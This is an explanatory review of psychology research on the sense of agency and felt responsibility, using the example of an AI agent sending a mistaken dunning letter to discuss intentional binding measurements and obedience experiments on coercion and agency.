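# Do people feel responsible for what an AI agent does on their behalf?

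## What does it mean to feel responsible for something an AI agent did?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on files, accounts, websites or devices. The person who sets it to work authorises acts that she does not perform herself and often cannot predict. Long before such systems existed, psychologists were studying the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling an event through one's own action. They have examined it in people who press buttons, obey orders, give orders and share tasks with machines. The subject matters in practice because a person who does not feel that an outcome is hers may check it less carefully beforehand and be slower to put it right afterwards.

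### The invoice case

The manager of a small office tells an AI agent to chase the unpaid invoices. The agent reads the accounts ledger, finds an invoice marked unpaid, emails the customer a letter threatening court proceedings, and reports within a minute that it has done so. But the customer's payment reached the bank last week, and nobody has updated the ledger.

The manager is the delegator, the person who instructs or authorises another person or a machine to act for her. The agent is the executor, which carries out the delegated act. If her director had told her to get the invoices chased and she had only relayed the instruction, she would have been an intermediary, someone who passes on an order she did not choose.

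| Version | What changes from the starting case | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| She writes and sends the letter herself | Nobody else acts; she picks the words and presses "send" | Executor of her own decision |
| Her director orders her to write and send it | She acts, but someone else has decided | Executor |
| She orders a colleague to chase the invoices | The executor is a person, who could object and could share the blame | Delegator |
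| She approves the agent's draft | She sees this letter beforehand, and it stays put until she says yes | Delegator |
| She lets a veto window lapse | She sees the draft beforehand, and it goes out unless she objects | Delegator |
| She learns of it the next morning | Hours pass before she knows what happened | Delegator |

Approving the draft and letting the window lapse both involve an approval step, a point at which an AI agent seeks or allows a human decision before it acts. With active approval, the agent acts only once the person says yes, while with a veto window it acts after a set period unless she objects. If the draft and the notice are otherwise identical, the only difference is whether her silence blocks the letter or lets it go out. Moving from no approval step to active approval changes two things at once, because she both learns about the letter and gains the power to stop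 it. An experiment that compares no approval step with active approval cannot show which of these changes mattered unless it also tests them separately.

The case is typical of what people now say they would delegate. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent rated nine scenarios from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. A dunning letter is both communication and professional work, so it is unclear how willing they would be to delegate one. In their free-text answers, respondents often wanted the agent to do much of the task while a human kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. These are stated preferences about written scenarios, and people may act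 differently in practice.

A person who wants the final say can exercise it in several ways. She may authorise the whole task in her first instruction. She may set standing permissions, so that the agent can read every invoice but send nothing to customers who owe more than a certain sum. She may answer requests for approval as they arrive, or set a period for objections. One task can combine all of these. Wheeler and colleagues open their paper with a fictional user who approves a reply to her landlord, a rebooked flight and two other items with a tap before finishing her coffee. It is unclear how much of each item she took in.

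### What she feels, what she did and what others hold her to

The sense of agency has two parts, a feeling and a judgement. In *The experience of agency*, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) describe the feeling as automatically registering, without using concepts, whether one is the agent. The judgement is a person's belief about who caused the event, based on the feeling as well as context, background beliefs and social norms. Researchers usually measure the judgement by asking people about it and the feeling indirectly, often through intentional binding, the finding that people judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than a comparable interval.

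The manager's immediate sense of having done something can differ from her later judgment about who did it. Suppose she clicks "approve" and the word "sent" appears at once. She may feel that she sent the letter, yet say an hour later, when someone asks, that the agent sent it. The reverse can also happen. The next morning, she may reason that her instruction set everything off and judge that she caused the letter to be sent, though she has no sense of having sent it.

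Writers on AI also use "agency" more broadly, to mean a general sense of being able to shape one's own life. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom linked their use to a gain in this ability. The study explicitly distinguishes this general sense from a direct feeling of control over particular actions and their consequences. The manager could feel more capable since she started using the agent and still feel that this letter had nothing to do with her.

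Felt responsibility is how far a person considers herself answerable for an outcome. It can be stronger or weaker than her sense of agency. A manager who comes back from holiday to find that her deputy instructed the agent may feel bound to apologise for what it did, because she runs the office. If the director ordered a letter, she may know that she sent it but think that the director should answer for it. Experimenters sometimes conflate the two. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) asked people how responsible they felt for the colour of a target on a screen, but had them answer on a slider from "no control" to "full control", so a rating could reflect either felt responsibility or the sense of agency.

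Causal contribution and actual control are facts about what happened, whatever the manager feels. She contributed causally if the letter would not have gone out without her. She had actual control if she could have stopped or changed it with the time and knowledge she had. In the starting case she contributed, but she had almost no control once the agent was running. If the director started the agent and she ignored its veto notice, she had control over the letter but did nothing to set it in motion. If the approval button were connected to nothing and the system sent all its letters at noon, clicking the button one second before noon might give her a vivid feeling of agency, even though she neither contributed nor had control.

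Attributed responsibility is how far other people hold a person answerable, whatever that person feels. The customer, who sees the manager's name at the foot of the letter, may blame her before she knows the letter exists. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to be an appropriate target for blame. Legal liability follows separate rules, and it may fall on an organisation in which no individual felt much responsibility or knew much about what happened.

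An English case resembles the invoice story. British Gas kept billing a Ms Ferguson after she had moved to another supplier, and sent letters threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. Collins writes in the *Solicitors Journal* that the letters continued even after she complained and was assured they would stop. When she claimed damages for harassment, the company argued that she had identified neither a senior person who knew of the letters nor an individual employee responsible for them. In a preliminary ruling in 2009, the Court of Appeal let her claim proceed because it was arguable, without finding British Gas liable. According to *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a summary of the judgment by the barristers' chambers 5RB, the court accepted that computer-generated letters can amount to harassment and saw no need for Ferguson to identify a "directing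 mind" who knew about them. The statute also has no defence of accidental harassment.

### The comparator account

Psychologists have two main explanations of where the sense of agency comes from, and they lead to different expectations about delegated acts. The first, the comparator account, grew out of research on motor control. When a person wants a light on, she forms a motor command to press the switch. Her brain keeps a copy of that command, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict what she will see and feel. If the light comes on as predicted, she registers the event as her own doing, but if it stays off or comes on in the wrong colour, the mismatch weakens her sense of agency. This explains why the sense of agency fades when an effect arrives late or in the wrong place.

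When someone else carries out the act, the manager still feels that she typed the instruction, because her motor commands produce keystrokes and text on her screen and the sensations match the predictions. But she issues no motor command for sending the letter, so there is no copy of a command, no prediction and nothing to compare. On this account, she therefore has no feeling of agency over the letter, whether a colleague or an AI agent sends it. If she approves the draft with a click, she makes a movement again. With practice she may come to predict the "sent" notice that follows, but she is unlikely to predict the customer's reaction. If she stays silent during a veto window, she makes no movement. An order from the director should not reduce her feeling of agency, because the movement and its effects are the same whoever decided on them.

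The weight these predictions deserve depends on how well the account applies to events beyond the body. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018) argue in *Sense of Agency for Movements* that the account arose from studies of sensations closely tied to one's own movements, whereas standard agency experiments concern events in the outside world. A letter that an AI agent sends to a customer is far removed from the user's own movements.

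Schreiner and colleagues tested the comparator account more directly. In each of two experiments, sixteen people aimed a pen at a target on a screen without seeing their arm or the cursor, and the screen sometimes showed a false hit or a false miss. If the comparator account were right, people should have felt a strong sense of agency when the screen correctly showed a miss after a bad movement, because the feedback matched the movement. Instead, they gave high ratings when the target turned green to signal a hit, whether or not they had hit it. In the first experiment, the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, favoured the goal model by more than 10<sup>116</sup> to one. One possible objection is that people cannot predict a near miss precisely enough to detect a mismatch when their arm is hidden. The second experiment allowed larger errors,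 and its results also favoured the goal model.

Everyone in those experiments moved a hand, so applying the findings to delegation is an extrapolation. If it holds, the manager should feel more agency when a real debtor pays than when the letter reaches a customer who owes nothing, even though the second case is the one where someone has to answer for what happened.

### The inference account

On the inference account, the feeling of having done something is a conclusion the mind draws from the evidence, much as an onlooker would. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), name three conditions for it: the thought must come shortly before the act (priority), it must fit what then happens (consistency), and no other cause should be apparent (exclusivity). People can therefore feel that they willed something they did not cause, or cause something without feeling that they willed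 it.

Wegner and Wheatley tried to produce the first of these errors in the laboratory. A student and a confederate of the experimenters rested their fingertips on a board mounted on a computer mouse and together steered a cursor around a picture of small toys. On some trials the confederate forced a stop on, say, a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" before or just after the stop. Students rated these forced stops as 52% intended on average, compared with 56% for stops they were free to make. Ratings of forced stops were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. The data are patchy, because forcing a stop often failed and only eight of the 51 students had usable answers at all four timings. Wegner and Wheatley also report the opposite error, from work by Wegner and Fuller. People who believed they were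 sensing a partner's finger movements answered easy questions correctly 87% of the time, but credited 37% of the influence to the partner, who had heard no questions.

People can feel some control over another person's movements. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had 33 students look into a mirror while someone hidden behind them put their own arms where the student's arms would be and followed a series of spoken instructions. Students who heard each instruction rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a seven-point scale, which is below the midpoint but higher than the 2.05 from students who heard nothing. Someone who delegates to an AI agent is in a different position, because they give the instructions rather than overhear them and usually don't see arms that could be their own carrying them out.

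The inference account makes more graded predictions for the invoice case. Writing the letter herself satisfies all three conditions. An order from the director adds a rival cause, so she should feel less agency even though she does the same physical work, which the comparator account does not predict. When the agent acts alone, she has thought only of chasing the invoices, not of threatening this customer, which weakens both priority and consistency. Reading and approving the draft puts this letter in her mind seconds before it goes. A veto notice may do so too, but an hour can pass between reading and sending, and Wegner and Wheatley suggest that a thought has to occur within about three to thirty seconds of the act to feel like its cause. They derived those figures from research on attention and short-term memory and did not measure them for willed action. If she first hears of the letter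 the next morning, the thought comes after the act and fails the priority condition.

Exclusivity is harder to judge. An agent that visibly weighs options and picks a tone looks like a separate cause, as a colleague would, while one that fills in a template looks more like a tool. Wegner and Wheatley also mention that people tend to give earlier events in a causal chain more weight than later ones, and the delegator acts first. Their account could therefore predict that she feels less agency because the agent is a competing cause, or more because she started the chain.

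Synofzik and colleagues think that neither account works alone. Inference after the fact comes too slowly to guide movement, and even crickets, which presumably draw no conclusions about authorship, can tell the sounds they make from other sounds. The comparator account does not easily explain the borrowed arms in the mirror, since the students never moved. They propose that the brain combines both sorts of cue and weights each by its reliability in the situation. Signals from one's own movement normally dominate because they are fast and precise. In a delegated act they carry almost no information about the outcome, so the weight should shift to what the manager had in mind beforehand, how the letter turned out and who else seemed to contribute. Software designers and employers can influence many of these cues, for example by changing what she reads before the letter is sent.

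## How is the sense of agency measured, and how far can the measure be trusted?

If a researcher asks the office manager whether she feels that she sent the letter, she has time to think about how her answer will sound. Researchers who use intentional binding don't have to ask her, because they infer the feeling from small errors people make when judging time.

### The original experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) coined the term "intentional binding" in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine people watched a hand circle a clock face on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). In some blocks of trials, they either pressed a key whenever they liked or heard a tone, and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In other blocks, each key press set off a tone 250 ms later, and they reported the time of either the press or the tone. When the press set off the tone,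 people judged the press to be later and the tone to be earlier than when each occurred alone.

Haggard and colleagues also tested whether an involuntary movement would have the same effect. They applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand, which made the hand twitch, and played the tone 250 ms later. As a further control, they applied the pulse to a spot where it caused a click but no twitch.

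| What came before the tone | Shift in the first event | Shift in the tone | Change in the perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without a twitch | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process for tying intentional actions to their effects. That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine people. Unlike a key press, the twitch was unexpected as well as unintentional, and they suggest that surprise may have made the twitch and the tone seem further apart in time.

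### How researchers take the measurement

Researchers usually call this apparatus the Libet clock, after Benjamin Libet, who used it in the 1980s to time people's conscious intentions. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, trace it back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt and describe how it works. To measure binding, a researcher goes through these steps:

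1. A pointer spins round a clock face with sixty marks, and the participant presses a key at a moment she chooses.
2. She reports where the pointer was when she pressed.
3. The researcher subtracts the true position from the reported one and converts the difference into time. If the pointer was at 30 and she says 40, her error is a sixth of a turn, which would be 427 ms on the clock that Haggard and colleagues used.
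4. The researcher averages her errors over many trials and subtracts her average error from trials in which the press came alone. The remainder is her shift for the press. The same steps give her shift for the tone.

On that clock, one mark is about 43 ms, so the 15 ms shift in the key press is a third of a mark. That is too small for anyone to detect on a single trial, and it shows up only in averages over blocks of 40. People also tend to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was, and because a key press lasts more than 200 ms, they may time different parts of it. Subtracting the baseline removes these errors only if they are equally large in both kinds of trial. Ivanof (2021) found in a doctoral thesis that the clock's speed, its radius and the instructions about when to act all affected binding. Effects of 60 ms measured on different clocks may therefore not be equivalent.

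In interval estimation, people estimate how many milliseconds passed between two events, without using the clock. In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) first trained participants on pairs of tones and told them how far off each estimate was. The participants then pressed a button in virtual reality, heard a tone 200, 400 or 800 ms later, and typed in their estimate of the gap. In the comparison trials, something other than the participant's own action starts the gap. Haering and Kiesel (2014) describe studies in which a key touches the person's finger before the tone sounds. Some researchers use two tones instead, but *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* warns that this removes the action and also changes the sensations, so a difference in the estimates may have nothing to do with agency.

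Suppose a participant judges a 500 ms interval to be 430 ms after her own key press and 490 ms after a passive touch. Her binding is the difference between the two estimates, 60 ms. Comparing her first estimate with the true interval would give 70 ms, but 10 ms of that error appears even when she does nothing. If she had judged the passive interval to be 420 ms, the same estimate of 430 ms would show no binding, because her own action would have made the interval seem longer than the passive touch did.

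The raw error can be misleading. In Wiesing and Zimmermann's first experiment, the true intervals averaged 467 ms, and people estimated them at 308 ms on average when the button moved by itself. The raw error would suggest 159 ms of binding even though the person had not acted. When people pressed the button themselves, they estimated 271 ms, so the binding was the 37 ms difference between the two estimates. With the Libet clock, the raw error can even suggest a shift in the wrong direction. In the 2002 experiment, people judged the involuntary twitch 56 ms too late when a tone followed it, as if the tone had attracted it. But they judged a twitch on its own 83 ms too late, so adding the tone shifted their judgment 27 ms earlier, away from the tone.

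The clock procedure and interval estimates may not measure the same thing. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a study by Siebertz and Jansen (2022) in which binding measured with the clock did not correlate with binding measured by interval estimates. In the 2002 paper, binding measured with the clock weakened sharply as the delay increased to 650 ms, but studies using interval estimates have found binding at delays of up to four seconds.

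### Intention, causation or predictability?

A person who presses a key to make a tone intends the tone, causes it and can predict when it will come. Any of these might shorten the perceived gap between the press and the tone. Which of them does so matters for delegation because an AI agent can separate intention, causation and prediction, and because researchers have used binding to compare people's own key presses with a computer's.

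In *Causal binding of actions to their effects*, Buehner and Humphreys (2009) tried to hold intention constant and vary only causation. Thirty-four students pressed one key in time with a first tone and another key in time with a second. In one condition the first key press set off the second tone, while in the other the computer played both tones whatever the students did. The students planned the same two presses in both conditions, yet they pressed the second key earlier, relative to its tone, when they had caused that tone. Buehner and Humphreys concluded that believing one event causes another makes the two seem closer together in time.

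Buehner and Humphreys noticed that their design had a weakness, because the second tone was easier to predict when students caused it. In the causal condition it always followed the press by the same delay, while in the other condition the delay depended on how well the student had timed the press. When they removed this difference in a second experiment with 35 students, the effect on the second key press disappeared. Students in the causal condition now made the first press later, which the researchers took to mean that students were moving the cause towards its effect. That may be right, but we would also expect the original effect to disappear if predictability had produced it.

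Haggard and colleagues had already found that predictability matters. In a second experiment, twelve students pressed a key and heard a tone after 250, 450 or 650 ms. When every trial in a block used the shortest delay, they judged the tone to be 97 ms earlier than it was. When the delays were mixed, they judged the tone after the shortest delay to be only 32 ms early, although they had made the same voluntary press.

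A stronger test of whether binding depends on intention removes the action altogether. Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found binding when the cause was mechanical rather than an intentional action. Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2019) then tried to match what people saw and felt with and without an action. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the team, explains that binding may not need intention if people perceive events with a common cause as closer together in space and time. Participants in virtual reality pressed a button, watched a replay of their own hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. They judged the gap before the tone equally short after the real and the replayed press, and longer when the button moved alone. In a follow-up experiment, however, participants reported more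 agency after pressing the button themselves than after watching the replay. Together, the experiments suggest that binding can stay the same while the sense of agency it is supposed to measure changes.

Wiesing and Zimmermann could not reproduce the result. In three experiments with 26 people each, participants judged the gap shorter after their own press than after the replay, by 64, 36 and 32 ms. The third experiment followed the original procedure closely and replayed each participant's own recorded movements. The researchers had suspected that the original result arose because people pull their estimates towards the middle of the range, which can hide differences between conditions. Their attempt to reduce this tendency had no measurable effect, so they tentatively attributed the original result to a less precise hand-tracking device.

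The conclusion that binding depends on intention rather than causation goes further than the experimental design allows. Besides intending the press, a person who presses a button feels her arm move and can better predict when the press will come than someone watching a replay. Since the button press preceded the tone in all three conditions, the experiments also cannot show how much binding a causal link produces by itself. They do make it hard to argue that a person's own action adds nothing to binding.

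More recent accounts treat binding as an estimate made under uncertainty. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes a Bayesian model that Tanaka published in 2024. In this model, a person has some prior belief that the action and the outcome share a cause, and an expectation of how soon a caused outcome should follow. She combines these with the interval she sensed, taking into account how uncertain each signal is. The more likely a common cause seems, the more her estimate of the interval shifts towards the delay she would expect if there were one.

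A much simplified version reproduces the earlier example:

estimate = (1 − *w*) × sensed interval + *w* × expected interval

Here *w* is the weight she gives to her expectation. Suppose she senses an interval of 500 ms but expects a tone that she caused to arrive after 300 ms. If *w* is 0.35 after her own key press, her estimate is 430 ms. If it is 0.05 after a passive touch, her estimate is 490 ms. The difference is the same 60 ms of binding, although the formula has no term for intention. Intention could still affect the result, since meaning to make the tone is good evidence of having made it. But the weight should also rise when the interval is harder to sense, so an experiment could increase binding just by making the events harder to time. Tanaka's model fits the time estimates of several observers, though Toida notes that not everyone seems to follow one Bayesian strategy.

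### Do binding and ratings agree?

If binding and ratings both measure the sense of agency, we might expect people who show more binding to report more agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested this with 78 people. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone, and held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. They also rated how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones. As a group they showed clear binding, but those with more of it did not give higher ratings. Neither measure correlated with sensory attenuation, the tendency to hear self-produced tones as quieter. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized correlation but could have missed a weak one. The ratings may have had little room to vary, because the key presses did produce the tones.

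*Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) likewise reports no relation between binding and scores on an agency questionnaire, in patients or in the comparison group. But the questionnaire asks about agency in general, and a person could feel in charge of her life without showing much binding to a tone.

Even if people who score high on one measure do not score high on the other, both measures might still respond to the same changes in a situation. *Time Warp* (Ebert and Wegner, 2009) varied whether an event was consistent with what the person had done. According to Toida, consistency increased both binding and people's reports that they had caused the event, although there were signs that one could change without the other. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) found a clearer difference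 between the measures. Participants first received either consistent or inconsistent feedback, and were then tested with feedback that was consistent half the time. Removing a short break before the test reversed the effect of the earlier feedback on ratings but not on binding.

Dewey and Knoblich describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall that comes closer to delegation. One person started a movement, and a second was moved passively along with them. Both showed binding, but only the one who started the movement reported a sense of agency. Toida also cites work by Schwarz and colleagues (2019) in which people's choice of action altered their ratings but not binding. Binding could therefore fail to reflect who made the decision, which is what distinguishes a delegator from an executor.

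In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) took both measures from 70 adults on every trial of a virtual reality experiment. Participants pressed a button to switch on a virtual light bulb, or kept still while an experimenter pushed their finger onto the button. The bulb lit up 200, 400 or 600 ms later. Participants then chose one of five estimates of the delay and rated from 1 to 5 how much they had caused the bulb to light. The virtual hands stayed still for 35 participants and copied the movements of the other 35.

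Both groups gave higher ratings when they pressed the button themselves. Binding appeared only in the group with moving hands, and only at a delay of 200 ms. At 600 ms, both groups judged the delay shorter after the experimenter's push than after their own press, the opposite of binding. The moving hands may not explain the difference between the groups, because the second group had also practised in front of a virtual mirror and gave their answers in a different way.

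Mariano and colleagues tested twelve correlations between ratings and time estimates, six in each group, and only one was significant. In the group with moving hands, people who judged the 200 ms delay after their own press to be shorter also tended to give higher ratings, with an absolute correlation of 0.48. Two features of the analysis weaken this as evidence that the measures agree. The researchers correlated the ratings with raw errors in time rather than with the difference from the passive trials, so the result may partly reflect how people judge short delays in general. They also used each person's averages, which cannot show whether someone feels more agency on the trials where she shows more binding.

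### Why ratings can mislead

The poor agreement between binding and self-reports could also be due to faults in the self-reports. *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates* (2025) notes that people misattribute agency in their reports, especially when an action turns out well. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* adds that people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and that asking them to reflect may change the experience.

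People have further reasons to adjust their answers when they rate responsibility. If the customer complains about the letter, the manager may want to avoid blame and say that the agent was responsible, or she may say that she takes full responsibility because a good manager is expected to. If the letter brings in a large payment, she has a reason to claim the credit. Her rating could change in each case while her private feeling stayed the same. Anonymous answers would remove some of the pressure, but she might still adjust her rating because she wants to think well of herself.

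The wording of the question also matters. Dewey and Knoblich asked people how confident they were that they had produced a tone, while Mariano and colleagues asked how far they had caused a light to come on. Neither question is about whether the person should answer for the result. Binding is protected from flattering answers, since few participants are likely to know which time estimate would make them look responsible, but this doesn't establish what binding measures.

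### What a change in each measure shows

With these limits in mind, a finding about delegation should claim no more than its measure can support.

| Finding | What one can say | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding falls, compared with a suitable baseline | People perceive the action and its outcome as further apart in time, which may mean a weaker feeling of agency | That they intended the outcome less, or feel less responsible for it |
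| Ratings of control fall | People report having had less control | That they had less actual control, or a weaker feeling of agency at the time |
| Ratings of responsibility fall | People say they are less answerable for the outcome | That they privately feel less answerable, or that others would blame them less |

If an approval button increased binding but left ratings of responsibility unchanged, the designer could conclude that users perceive their click and the agent's action as closer together in time, but not that they feel more responsible. If the ratings rose and binding stayed the same, she could conclude that users accept more responsibility when asked, even though they don't perceive the two events as any closer in time.

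## Do people who follow orders feel less responsible?

If the director orders the manager to write and send the letter, the manager types the same words and presses the same button as if the letter had been her own idea, but the decision came from the director. Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments of the 1960s, thought this difference could change how a person experiences her own act.

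### Milgram's agentic state

Milgram's volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to another person, who was only pretending to feel them. An experimenter told them to continue, and 65% went on to give shocks they thought were dangerous. Milgram proposed that obedient people undergo an "agentic shift" into an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and leave responsibility for the result with whoever gave the order. The name is confusing because "agent" here means a representative who acts for someone else, so a person in the agentic state should have a weaker sense of agency.

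People who say they were only following orders might be describing what they felt at the time, or they might be giving an excuse they thought of afterwards and perhaps came to believe. Defendants at the Nuremberg trials said it when they had a strong motive to avoid blame, and people who have just hurt a stranger in a laboratory have a milder version of that motive. Milgram's results could not show whether such people were describing a real feeling or making an excuse. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) note that he studied how readily people obeyed, and that nobody had systematically examined what people experienced while obeying.

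The same motive could influence any answer people give about responsibility, so Caspar and her team measured intentional binding, which is harder for people to distort. If orders change the experience of acting, people should judge the gap between a key press and its effect to be longer when they obey than when they choose for themselves.

### The money and shock experiments

In the first experiment, pairs of female students who did not know each other sat face to face. One had a keyboard with two keys. Pressing one key earned her 5p and harmed her partner, while the other key did neither. For 39 of the 58 students in the analysis, the harm was the loss of 5p. For the other 19, it was a painful electric shock that made the partner's hand twitch visibly. Either key produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and the student wrote down how long she thought the gap had lasted. The students swapped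 roles halfway through, so unlike Milgram's volunteers, they knew from experience that the harm was real.

Each student completed 60 trials in each of four conditions. In a second experiment, 20 students, all in the shock version, also rated how responsible they had felt in each condition, from 0 to 100%.

| Condition | What happened | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | The student decided whether to harm her partner, while the experimenter looked elsewhere | 87% |
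| Orders | The experimenter stood beside her and told her on each trial whether to do it | 35% |
| Active control | She pressed a key when she liked, and only the tone followed | 56% |
| Passive control | The experimenter pushed her finger down on the key | 18% |

In the first experiment, students estimated the gap at 370 ms on average when they chose freely and 437 ms when they followed orders. In the second, the averages were 366 and 424.5 ms. Differences in how much harm the students did are unlikely to explain the longer estimates under orders. In the first experiment, students who could give shocks did so on 31 of 60 trials when they chose freely, and the experimenters ordered shocks on 30. Students who could take money did so on 34 trials when they chose freely, while one experimenter ordered them to take it on 30 trials and the other on 50. Adjusting for the difference between chosen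 and ordered harm did not change the result.

The researchers found no sign that the effect of orders depended on the kind of harm or on whether a trial involved harm at all. This counts somewhat against the view that people distance themselves from an act only to excuse it, because a student who obeys an order not to take her partner's money has done nothing that needs an excuse.

The second experiment also measured the N1, an electrical brain response that peaks roughly a tenth of a second after a sound. The N1 to the tone averaged 10.7 microvolts after a free choice and 8.2 after an order, although the tones were identical and equally predictable. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the brain processes the outcome of an action less when someone else has ordered it.

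They also conclude that obeying an order may feel more like a passive movement than a voluntary one, since time estimates did not differ detectably between the ordered and passive conditions. This conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a difference among 20 or even 58 people does not show that the two experiences are alike, and the other measures did distinguish them. Students rated themselves about twice as responsible for an ordered press as for a push on the finger. Their N1 was smaller after an ordered press than after a push, which losing voluntary control cannot explain alone. Perhaps the order took some of their attention away from the tone.

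The time estimates make it harder to dismiss "only following orders" as a story that people invent later, because students gave them within seconds of each press. But the much larger fall, from 87% to 35%, was in the ratings. Students gave these at the end of the session, and a wish to avoid blame could easily have influenced them. A low rating could also be accurate, since a student who did as she was told had less to do with the decision than one who made it. Caspar and colleagues say that their result does not excuse anyone, since the law can hold people responsible for what they did even if they had little sense of agency at the time.

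The result fits the inference account better than the comparator account, because only the inference account predicts that an order weakens the sense of agency. However, the free-choice trials always came before the ordered trials in the first experiment, so students might have judged time differently just because they were further into a long session. The ordered trials also differed in that an experimenter stood beside the student and spoke to her.

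### What happened in later experiments

In *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the money version online and dealt with some of these problems. Half of the 42 people they analysed started with orders and half with free choice. The experimenter left the online meeting before the task began, and a recording gave the instructions. Nobody swapped roles, because the "victim" was not a real participant. This avoided another problem with the original, in which students who had received many shocks tended to give more on their own turn.

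People judged the gap to be 348 ms when they chose and 370 ms when they obeyed. Which block came first made no detectable difference to these estimates, but it did affect how people rated their autonomy. They gave the free-choice block a score of 7.0 when it came first and 4.9 when it followed the block of orders. Akyüz and colleagues did not check whether participants believed that the victim existed. If some didn't, the experiment still shows that instructions affect time judgements, but it is weaker evidence about obeying an order to harm someone. It also measured autonomy, which is not the same as felt responsibility.

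In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) got a more mixed result. They tested 25 people in a brain scanner and then had their 25 partners do the shock task outside it. In the scanner, orders had no effect on the time estimates on average. Outside it, people judged the gap to be 16 ms longer under orders, a difference that just passed a one-sided statistical test.

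| Experiment | People analysed | Setting | How much longer the gap seemed under orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first experiment | 58 | Experimenter beside the participant | 67 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second experiment | 20 | Experimenter beside the participant | 58.5 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | 25 | Recorded orders, experimenter in another room | No increase (1 ms shorter) |
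| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | 25 | Ordinary computer and keyboard | 16 ms |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | 42 | Online, recorded orders, no experimenter | 21 ms |

In the 2021 paper, participants' average responsibility rating in the scanner fell from 855 to 316, in the arbitrary units of the scale, when they obeyed orders. The "preserved" sense of agency and responsibility under coercion in the paper's subtitle refers to individuals whose binding or ratings fell relatively little. Those people tended to show more activity under orders in a part of the medial frontal cortex that researchers associate with choosing actions and with conflict between competing plans. This is a correlation across 25 people, so it cannot show that the brain activity protected their sense of agency.

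People whose responsibility ratings fell further under orders also tended to show a larger loss of binding in their time estimates, with a correlation of 0.38. Many other studies have found no such relationship (see the previous section). Caspar and colleagues suggest that binding may be closer to judgements of control or responsibility than to judgements of who caused an event. For instance, someone on an unfamiliar bicycle may know that she is causing its movements but feel little control over them.

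Caspar and colleagues suspect that the effect on time estimates disappeared in the scanner because an order has less force when the person giving it is in another room. They point out that Milgram's volunteers disobeyed far more often when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Akyüz and colleagues removed the experimenter altogether and still found an effect. Participants in the scanner also could not see their own hands, used an unfamiliar response box and showed less binding overall. Unlike everyone tested outside the scanner, they had not yet played the "victim". Because the two groups differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

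The scanner experiment matched the two conditions more closely than the first experiment did. A voice began every trial, saying either "You can decide" or what to do, and participants learned which key did what only afterwards. If some of the 67 ms effect in the first experiment came from hearing a command or from having someone close by, removing these differences should shrink the effect. The later experiments are consistent with this, but they changed too many other things to confirm it.

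All of these experiments use "coercion" in a weak sense. No one threatened the participants, and threatening them would have been unethical. An employee who could lose her job for refusing is under more pressure, and it is unclear whether that threat would make her feel even less agency or make her think harder about what she was doing.

### Soldiers and officers

People in the armed forces take orders as part of their job, so they might experience them differently from students. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 male civilian students with 38 cadets who had just started officer training at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Both groups did the shock task. A captain in uniform gave the orders to half of each group, and a scientist in civilian clothes gave them to the rest.

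Because people use a scale of milliseconds in different ways, the researchers converted each estimate to a standard score, which shows how far it lies above or below that person's average. Civilians averaged −0.17 when they chose and 0.11 when they obeyed, so the gap seemed longer under orders, as before. Cadets showed no significant difference, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference by about four to one. Who gave the orders made no detectable difference. The N1 response to the tone was smaller under orders in both groups.

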